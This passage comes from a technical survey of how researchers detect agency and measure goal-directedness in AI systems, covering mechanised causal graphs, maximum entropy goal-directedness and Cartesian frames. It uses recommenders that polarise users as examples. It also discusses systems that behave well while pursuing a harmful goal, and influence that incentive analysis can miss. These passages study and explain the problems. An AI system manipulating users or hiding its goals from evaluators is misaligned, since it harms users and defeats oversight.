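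In all four rows, the verdict matches that of the test for additive intent, in which we guarantee the outcome and see whether the alternative then does as well. The two tests can disagree, though. Suppose moderate users click polarising posts at a rate of 0.4 and extreme users click calm posts at a rate of 0.4. The system polarises users but would switch to calm posts if opinions couldn't change, so it adapts. Yet guaranteeing an extreme opinion doesn't make calm posts more attractive, so there is no additive intent.

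### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that Algorithms 1 and 2, applied one after the other, recover the true diagram. As in the completeness proofs for incentives, the experimenter makes every variable on a path from decision to utility copy the one before it, so that the agent does best by choosing 1. Inverting the function for the utility makes 0 the best choice, and the agent's switch reveals the terminal arrow. If the experimenter then cuts off all the effects of the decision, every rule is equally good and the agent has no reason to switch. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

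- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from decisions to utilities join up everything that belongs to one agent, and never join the decisions and utilities of different agents.
- Every agent maximises its expected utility after every change of mechanism, and in every situation it could face, including ones that its own policy would avoid.
- An agent that finds several rules equally good always picks the same one, by a fixed order of preference.
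- Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
- The experimenter can give each variable any deterministic function of its parents, in a way that the agents can learn about.

Kenton and colleagues say the assumption about separate agents excludes cases of interest, and describe the other assumptions as more benign. The others seem less benign for trained systems. Training rarely produces the best response in situations that hardly ever occur. Two training runs from different random starting points can also produce different but equally good rules, and an experimenter could mistake the difference for adaptation. Nor can experimenters always set functions at will. Swapping the effects in the recommender example would mean making calm posts radicalise people, which engineers could do to simulated users but not to real ones.

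Detecting a decision requires weaker conditions than recovering the whole diagram. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also have an intervention that changes the best policy and that the agent can learn about. Under these conditions, though, the algorithm may also label some variables as decisions when they are not.

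This test requires retraining the system from scratch for each combination of mechanism settings. If a model has one decision variable and nine others, and the mechanism for each of those nine has only two settings, there are 512 combinations and so 512 training runs. The paper mentions that more efficient search procedures exist for some kinds of graph. In an online discussion, Kenton suggested merging variables when the test would take too many runs. He expected the merged model to still show whether a system contains any agents, but not how many, though he had no results on this.

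Algorithm 3 also guarantees that if we convert a diagram that meets the assumptions into a mechanised graph and back, we get the same diagram. The reverse round trip additionally requires that every mechanism with an incoming arrow has an incoming terminal arrow. Otherwise, the diagram loses information, because it can't show that a chance variable's mechanism responds to another mechanism.

### Agents that the algorithms merge or miss

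Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the assumption about separate agents. In one, a robot assists a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The human acts, the robot watches and acts, and then they repeat this once. They share one utility, which depends on the human's preferences and all their actions. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent because terminal arrows connect them all to the same utility. An analyst who relied on that diagram could not ask whether the robot manipulates the human, because it shows the human's choices as the robot's own.

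The paper suggests that memory might help to distinguish one agent from two. In many models, a single agent can choose its decision rules one at a time, without any circular dependence among them. But when a human signals a preference to a robot, the best signal depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the best interpretation depends on how the human signals. This circular dependence could be evidence of two agents, but the paper leaves the idea for later work.

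The other example has an agent whose decision can't affect its own utility, although its policy can. Suppose a site rewards its recommender for the length of the posts people write, and the writers want views. Each day the recommender decides whether to promote long posts or short ones, and each writer picks a length without knowing that day's decision. If the writers' habits are fixed, the recommender's decision today can't change the length of today's posts. All its rules earn the same reward, so by the assumption about ties it never switches, and the algorithm labels both its choice and its reward as chance variables. But writers do learn what gets promoted, so a recommender that always promotes long posts will get long posts.

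A system trained over many months, while the writers adapted to it, might well discover this. Kenton and colleagues say that their assumptions exclude such strategies, and they leave open which agents would learn them. This seems the more serious gap for safety, because the missed influence works through other people's expectations of the system, and any widely used system creates such expectations.

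### Games with several agents

The case of the writers is a game theory problem, and some of the tools also come from game theory. Koller and Milch called one decision rule strategically relevant to another if changing the first could make the second no longer the best choice. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to all the mechanisms in a game, including those of chance variables and utilities. It also requires the arrows in the game's diagram to be causal, and calls the result a causal game.

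The main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system is given the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gains 5 from a job and loses 1 by going to university if they are hard-working, or 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone who didn't go. Because no graduates apply, a rule of rejecting them doesn't lower the firm's payoff.

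Suppose somebody sends every worker to university. If the hiring system's rule is already fixed, the system rejects them all, and the workers lose 1.5 on average. If the firm learns of the change before choosing its rule, it can work out that a degree now carries no information about temperament. The firm would gain 0.5 on average by hiring everyone and lose 0.5 by rejecting everyone, so it hires them all, and the workers gain 3.5 on average. Hammond and colleagues call the change a post-policy intervention when the rule is already fixed and a pre-policy intervention when the agents can respond. Kenton and colleagues match these to object-level and mechanism interventions, respectively.

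Hammond and colleagues also calculate the outcome of a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability one half. If the firm knows about the lottery, it again hires everyone, and the workers' average payoff is 4.25.

Games like this have several equilibria. Without an intervention, the workers might average 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium, and a user can ask for the best case, the worst case or what holds in all of them. Kenton and colleagues instead assume that the model has a single solution after every intervention, which makes the algorithms simpler but leaves out much of what happens in strategic settings.

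The framework also allows different standards of rationality, such as requiring only a good enough policy, and the choice of standard can change the arrows. If the worker must choose well in every situation, the proportion of lazy workers is irrelevant to the worker's rule, because each worker knows their own temperament. If the worker need only do well on average, the proportion becomes relevant, because in a population with no lazy workers, any rule for lazy workers would count as a best response. So whether a policy counts as responding to some fact can depend on what we assume about situations that never arise.

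Later papers build on these games. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) continues the work on interventions, and *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) adds uncertainty about the causal structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the graphs to classify theories of how an agent's own choice should affect what it expects to happen. The recommender raises a similar question, because its choice has no effect on the writers, but being the kind of system that makes that choice does.

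### When mechanisms are not independent

Much work on causal machine learning relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one variable's mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. The standard example is altitude and air temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same everywhere. Researchers use the principle to infer causal structure from data and to apply what a model has learned to new settings.

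Agents violate both parts of the principle. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule, and anyone who knows that a hungry mouse always goes right on ordinary ice can infer where the cheese usually is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for every decision rule and every mechanism strategically relevant to one. They expect it to fail for data about societies and for data that reinforcement learning systems generate during training. Hammond and colleagues likewise note that it fails in games.

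Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can identify the dependent mechanisms, so that researchers can keep using the principle for the rest. But the algorithm needs experiments on the mechanisms themselves, and researchers often use the principle because they can't run such experiments.

### Use and criticism since 2022

Kenton and colleagues work through all their examples on paper, with a handful of variables and assumed responses, and nobody appears to have published a run of the algorithms on a trained system. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a summary for general readers, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) say that the algorithms describe an experiment that can help assess whether a system contains an agent. When readers of another summary pressed Kenton and colleagues on whether anybody could carry it out, one of the researchers replied that an algorithm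 for listing all the agents in an environment was not yet possible. That researcher saw the work's value as mainly conceptual and thought it enough that the experiment could be run in principle.

Roman Leventov, a commenter on that summary, doubted that the paper offers a valid way of discovering agents from data. He argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and it can be observed only through the variable it governs, then it is a product of the modeller's imagination. He also objected to the distinction between object-level variables and mechanisms. Using repeated episodes assumes that policies change slowly, over many rounds, but people and other reflective agents can change their whole policy after a single event, and other agents take this into account. In such cases an arrow should run from an object-level variable to a mechanism, which Algorithm 1 treats as an error.

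Another reader thought the definition worked well once someone had divided the variables into the two kinds, but saw no objective way to divide them in a physical system, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One author agreed that the method relies on the division and pointed to the appendix on the gambling machine, where the division follows from which events repeat. This answers the objection for systems that learn over clearly separated rounds. It helps less with a language model that learns of a change from its prompt and adjusts halfway through a task, because it isn't obvious where one round ends and the next begins. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and treats the choice of what counts as meaningful adaptation as arbitrary.

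Other writers have adopted Kenton and colleagues' definition without the algorithms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on that definition, and requires among other things that a system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The original definition doesn't mention such a representation, since it concerns only how the policy responds to changes in its effects.

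*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a mathematical link between the two. If we know an agent's optimal policy under every mixture of interventions on single variables, then, except in a negligible set of special cases, we can work out the causal graph of everything upstream of the agent's utility, along with its probabilities. The method looks for the exact point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left in a fraction $m$ of episodes and leaves it to chance in the rest. The cheese is then on the right with probability $q(1-m)$, and the mouse should switch to going left once this falls below one half. If it switches at $m = 4/9$, the experimenter can infer that $q$, the probability that the cheese is on the right when left to chance, is 0.9. This works only because the mouse responds optimally to every mixture. A system that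 adapted to a few large changes and ignored the rest would still be an agent under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, but its choices would reveal much less about the world.

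## Inferring goals from how well they predict behaviour

Running the adaptation test on a trained system requires retraining it many times. Someone who can only watch the system might instead ask whether assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does. This idea comes from Dennett, who contrasted strategies for predicting a system's behaviour. With the physical stance, we work out what the system will do from its construction and the laws of physics. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires. On his view, attributing a goal to a system is justified to the extent that it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

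*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would need a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

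### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps what a system has observed and done so far to its next action. An "agent" is a utility function, together with the prediction that the system picks a best action for that utility with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action otherwise. The observer averages over many devices to get $M_d$, the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device. Averaging over goals and values of $\epsilon$ gives $M_g$, the probability if it is an agent. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

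$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter could steer a triangle along any path through the grid. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a gap of 6.9 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

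| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent hypothesis's score for the path with the switch comes from a version that lets agents occasionally change goals. If agents can't change goals, the score is 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device. On the random path, both hypotheses predicted worse than guessing uniformly among the four directions, which would have scored 138.6. The method still assigns a 0.92 probability to the triangle being a device, because it considers only these two hypotheses.

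A hypothesis that predicts behaviour well also allows a shorter description of it. The direct run to the balloon takes about 16 bits to describe given the agent hypothesis and 26 given the device hypothesis. Kenton and colleagues object that there is no shortening to measure when a system has very few possible behaviours, because the description of a single binary choice can't be made any shorter. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues support this objection. If a mouse can't see the cheese and goes right in all $n$ episodes, both hypotheses give this behaviour a probability of $1/(n+1)$, so the probability of agency stays at one half however many episodes we watch.

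The objection is weaker when the system faces varied situations. For example, the cheese might be on each side half the time, and the mouse might see it and always run to it. A device would need a separate habit for each side to behave this way, while an agent would need only one goal. The probability that the mouse is an agent then rises to 0.77 after ten episodes and 0.96 after a hundred.

Kenton and colleagues also object that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it can classify something that is optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

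*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) raises a more general difficulty by proving that for every deterministic policy, there is some combination of goal and environment for which that policy is the only optimal one. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. If observers may attribute any goals and beliefs they like, they can therefore interpret every deterministic system as a perfect agent. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a challenge for the approach of Orseau and colleagues, and admit that their own framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others.

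Orseau and colleagues partly address this by giving longer descriptions less weight. A goal that spells out every action needs about as long a description as the device it imitates, so it gets no more weight. But in their most general version, a device can contain an all-purpose program for pursuing goals. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strong the evidence for agency can become. They also suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute.

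Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal states can consistently represent beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This method requires access to the system's internal dynamics and does not compare predictions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypothesis that a system has a goal with pure chance instead of with a set of devices. It defines a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. This gives a number, so a system can be more or less goal-directed.

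To get a prediction from a utility function, we need to know how competent the system is. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that some policy can attain, and for each level take the most random policy that attains it. This choice assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision $d$ made after observing $s$, these policies have the form

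$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid d', s])}$$

They are called softly optimal, because better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At zero the policy is random, as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimum, and at negative values it favours bad actions. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the margin by which the best-fitting member of this family predicts the system's real policy $\pi$ better than chance does:

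$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options at each.

In their main example there is no ice. A mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and approaches it with probability 0.8. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The 0.8 is a success rate, and the expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The softly optimal policy that earns the same has $\beta = \log 2$, and it also approaches the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-score for predicting the mouse is

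$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$$

Random guessing has a log-score of log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always approaches the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its log-score is 0 and its MEG is 0.69. Each choice by this mouse doubles the odds of the goal hypothesis against chance, while each choice by the 0.8 mouse multiplies them by about 1.2 on average.

When a system makes many decisions, the value of an action depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It values each action by a recursion that runs backwards from the last step:

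$$Q_\beta(s,d) = \mathbb{E}\left[U + \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\beta(s',d'))\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the term with the logarithm is a smoothed maximum over the next actions. The algorithm starts from a guess for $\beta$, computes these values and the softly optimal policy they imply, and compares that policy's expected utility with the real system's. It raises $\beta$ if the real system's expected utility is higher and lowers $\beta$ if it is lower. For the 0.8 mouse, a guess of $\beta = 0$ gives a policy with expected utility 0, below the mouse's 0.6, so $\beta$ rises until it reaches log 2. The fit has a single peak in $\beta$, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best value.

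### What the score depends on

Doubling every payoff leaves a decision problem unchanged, so it shouldn't change how goal-directed the system looks. But if we fixed $\beta$ at 1, doubling the payoffs from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 would raise the log-score for predicting the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018. MEG avoids this because the best-fitting $\beta$ halves when the payoffs double. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no rescaling or shift of the utility changes MEG.

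Their result also holds when the utility is multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the same 0.69 as one that always runs to it. They defend this by arguing that neither behaviour is likely to be an accident, and mention that one could add a minus sign to the score for systems that do worse than chance.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any utility its decisions can't affect. All policies then earn the same utility, so the most random policy that earns that amount is the uniform one, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that in a grid without cheese, wandering about pursues cheese as well as any other behaviour. A score of zero there means only that the behaviour provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese.

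Often we suspect that a system is trying to affect something without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences. In such cases the analyst names one or more target variables, and the score is the highest that any utility function of those variables achieves. For the mouse that sees the cheese, the scores for three choices of target are as follows:

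| Behaviour | Whether it gets the cheese | Its position | Its position and the cheese's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always approaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Approaches it with probability 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cheese-seeker scores zero for position because it chooses a side only to get the cheese. It goes left half the time and right half the time, so no fixed preference between the two sides predicts where it goes. For the same reason, the target for a system that follows instructions has to include the instruction.

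An intermediate variable can also look just like a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if variables $S$ d-separate the decisions from a target $T$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

They call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal. In the earlier example, the mouse on the ice can't see the cheese, and the mouse's position d-separates its choice from its utility, so it must score at least as high for position as for cheese. The adaptation test could distinguish these two goals by cutting the link between position and cheese, but MEG can't. But the theorem also means that an observer can detect goal-directedness before the system achieves a distant goal. If the state of the world tomorrow d-separates today's decisions from next week's outcome, a system directed at that outcome will already look directed at tomorrow's state.

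As the last column of the table shows, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target is rich enough to describe the policy's own actions in each situation. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative. The score can also be misleadingly low if the analyst leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns. They recommend treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness from a particular set of variables, since a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

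### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They computed MEG for this true reward and for an unknown utility, represented by a small neural network fitted to the behaviour.

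In one experiment they lengthened the goal region from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | True reward | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They conclude that an easier goal gives a lower score, because more policies do well at it and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. However, the score rises again with four goal squares. The score for the unknown utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the true reward does. With one goal square, the fitted utility scored below the true reward, although the best possible fit should score at least as high. The search through neural networks can miss the best fit, so these figures are only lower bounds.

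The other experiment used policies that chose a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the best action otherwise. As $\epsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The true-reward score drops most steeply between $\epsilon = 0$, where it is 37.8, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. This is probably partly because the score is based on a model of softly optimal policies, which rarely make serious mistakes, while a random step next to a cliff can easily be a serious mistake. A system that has the goal may therefore still score low if its mistakes differ from those the model predicts.

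### Side effects and untested situations

A system can have a high MEG score for something it affects only as a side effect. The redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, always shows polarising posts, and these always make users extreme. We can therefore predict its choices perfectly by assuming that it prefers extreme users. This gives it the maximum MEG score of 0.69 for user opinion, the same as the original system, which polarises users to get clicks.

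The scores would distinguish the two systems if the users were more varied. Suppose half the users belong to a second group, which the system can recognise. While moderate, they click calm posts with probability 0.6 and polarising posts with probability 0.5, and once extreme they click either with probability 0.8. The original system still polarises everyone, because that leads to clicks with probability 0.8, and it still scores 0.69 for opinion. The redesigned system shows calm posts to the second group, so no fixed preference about opinions predicts its choices, and its score for opinion drops to zero. Variety also lowers the score of an object that is optimal by accident. The rock gets the maximum score in a model with a single pipe, but zero in a model with ten equally common pipe widths if it fits only one of them.

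The result therefore depends on which situations the data contain. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. They suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ones that predict behaviour only under the usual conditions, but they leave this to later work.

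The two approaches need different data. For MEG, an analyst can use recordings of the system's behaviour, but must also be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the system or decide which variables are mechanisms. The adaptation test requires both, with a newly trained policy for each change, but it shows what the system would do if its actions had different effects, which can't be determined from recordings in one environment.

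*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that recordings of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to predict its choices in new conditions, even if we know its goal. In one example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to maximise good outcomes, and has correctly learned that A succeeds for 40% of patients and B for 60%. We then give the system new patients whose blood pressure has already been corrected with a second drug. In one causal model that fits all the earlier data, A succeeds for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. In another that fits equally well, A succeeds for 80% and B for 40%. We don't know which model the system has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

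Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the data rule out a choice. In this example, we could be sure that the system would reject A only if two probabilities summed to more than 1: that a patient given B has good blood pressure and a good outcome, and that a patient given A has good blood pressure and a bad outcome. They sum to 0.6. Only 40% of the original patients had good blood pressure, so the sum could never have exceeded 0.8.

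### Newer measures

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) starts from the idea that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions. It compares two ways of sampling policies by dividing the probability of the observed policy under the method that produces more goal-directed policies by its probability under the other method. This does not require guessing the system's particular goal.

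Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse goal-directedness with performance. A system may do badly because it lacks the ability, however hard it tries. They measure how much of its ability a system uses:

$$\text{share of ability used} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{able}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

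Here $r$ is the system's average total reward, $r_{\text{random}}$ is what it would earn by acting at random, and $r_{\text{able}}$ is the most that a system with the same capabilities could earn. Suppose the 0.8 mouse can't see the cheese and has a poor sense of smell, so that 0.8 is the best success rate it could manage. Its score is then 1. If the same mouse were capable of finding the cheese every time, its score would be 0.6. MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

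Capability is hard to measure separately. Everitt and colleagues do it by splitting a task into parts. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They test how accurately the model estimates one block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build with the same accuracy. This works only if the analyst can identify all the relevant skills and the model performs as well as it can on the separate parts.

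Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, worry that a system with a harmful goal could behave well whenever that served the goal. They compare a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves. They also train probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, to recover where in the grid the model represents itself and the goal as being. They can then check whether a bad move was reasonable given a mistaken internal map of the grid. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of agent criteria, describes a more legal approach, the Functional Intentionality Test. Chiappetta and Mahari designed the test by drawing on American case law and philosophy. Among other things, they grade how well a system keeps to a goal when someone tries to redirect it.

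Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of this can yield an objective measurement. They ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, wants this particular piece, or wants to stave off hunger, when all three goals predict the same run across the grid. The problem is harder when there are other agents. If two mice are racing for the cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, the observer needs a model of what each mouse expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone.

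## Whether the answer depends on how the system is modelled

Before running any of these tests, an analyst has to choose a frame, which means deciding which variables to include and where the agent ends and its environment begins. If two analysts use different frames and reach different verdicts on the same recommender, one of them may have made a mistake, or the question may have no answer until someone picks a frame. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* defends the second view, on which agency depends on the frame as well as the system.

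### What an observer has to supply

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* starts from a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, under which a system has agency if it is distinct from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that checking any of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

We need a boundary to distinguish a system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the agent in a neural network could be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers, with everything else belonging to the environment. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that even the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary.

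Whether a system originates its own actions depends on which causal variables we include in the model. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we could call the fall the wall's own action, but if we include the ball and its operator, we can trace the fall back to them.

McGregor and colleagues point out that every behaviour fits some goal. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. An observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful. The observer also needs a standard for what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy might count as adapting because it produces different actions for different inputs, or it might not, because it always produces the same action for the same input.

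The paper describes its argument as purely philosophical. It gives no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and it leaves open how to choose one. Its supporting claims are also weaker than its conclusion that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame. For example, it claims that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. Even if that is true, other systems could still count as agents in every frame anyone would seriously propose.

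The paper also calls the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from their being necessary. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of taste, because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed measured from the roadside into one measured from a passing train. Agency's dependence on a frame would be equally harmless if we had rules for converting between frames.

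### Moving the boundary

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives some rules of this kind. A Cartesian frame is a triple $(A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of options open to the agent, $E$ is the set of states the environment could be in, and $\cdot$ gives the possible world that results from each combination of option and state. We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state.

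Suppose that one component of a website picks the topic of each post and another picks its tone, and that users become extreme only if they see an angry post about politics. If the agent is the component that picks the tone, the component that picks the topic is part of its environment:

| Choice of tone | Topic is sport | Topic is politics |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | moderate | moderate |
| Angry | moderate | extreme |

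Garrabrant's original post on the theory, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, defines controlling an outcome as being able to both ensure and prevent it. An agent can ensure an outcome if some row contains only that outcome, and prevent it if some row doesn't contain it. The tone component can prevent extreme opinions by choosing calm posts, but it can't ensure them, because the topic may be sport. The topic component can also prevent them, by choosing sport, but can't ensure them, so neither component controls the user's opinion.

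If we draw the boundary around both components, the combined agent has four options and its environment has only one state. It can ensure an extreme opinion with an angry political post and prevent one with any other post, so it does control the user's opinion. An auditor who examined each component separately would miss this.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the move from the combined agent to one component "externalizing", because it makes some of the agent's choices part of the environment. The reverse is "internalizing". They also define a way to make the description coarser by merging possible worlds that differ only in details we want to ignore. The table above is already coarse, since it records only the user's opinion. If it also recorded the tone of the post, the tone component would then control the tone.

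The boundary also affects what an agent can observe. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent observes whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. Someone who can only decide in advance whether to take an umbrella doesn't observe the rain, because "take it only if it rains" isn't among their options. If we draw the boundary around both the person and the weather, the combined agent controls the rain but can't observe it. A bystander with only one option trivially observes everything but has no control. Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same property, as long as the environment has at least one possible state.

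These conversion rules apply only to an agent's options. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of utility for later work, so we can't use the theory to determine whether the website is trying to make users extreme. It also gives no reason to prefer one boundary over another.

### Modelling only the critic

Incentives can also disappear when an analyst treats only one component as an agent. One example is the actor–critic method, described earlier. Kenton and colleagues model a single round of it. The critic produces a list $Q$ with an estimate of the reward for every possible action, and the actor picks an action $A$. The action affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the real reward:

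$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this system to question the reliability of incentive analysis. The system learns to influence the state to get more reward, but an analyst could miss this by using a diagram that seems reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. In that diagram, the critic's estimates affect its utility through $Y$ but not through the state or the reward, so the critic has no instrumental control incentive on either. The analyst would therefore conclude that the system isn't trying to influence them.

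Suppose the actor picks posts for the original recommender and the reward is actual clicks. The critic learns that polarising posts earn more, so the actor shows them. If an experimenter swaps the effects of calm and polarising posts on opinions, the critic revises its estimates and the actor switches to calm posts. If the experimenter freezes the critic's estimates before the swap, the actor keeps showing polarising posts. The effect of posts on opinions therefore shapes the actor's rule through the critic's rule. An ordinary causal diagram can't show this because it has no arrows between rules.

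Kenton and colleagues' algorithms recover a diagram with two agents, which avoids the false conclusion. The correct conclusion still doesn't follow, because the instrumental control incentive is defined only for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents should capture the actor and critic's joint influence, but they don't provide one.

A less detailed diagram works better. Dropping $Q$, $Y$ and $W$ leaves $A \to S \to R$, where one agent chooses the action and the reward is its utility. That agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state, as we would expect.

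Kenton and colleagues regard both the two-agent diagram and the less detailed one as accurate. They reject the diagram that shows only the critic as an agent because it treats the actor's choice as a chance variable, whereas experiments would show that the actor changes its rule in response to the critic's.

### One diagram for two click predictors

The recommender redesigned to maximise predicted clicks has the opposite problem, because one diagram fits two systems that behave differently. The diagram has no path from the changed opinion to the reward, but it doesn't show how engineers obtained the click predictor.

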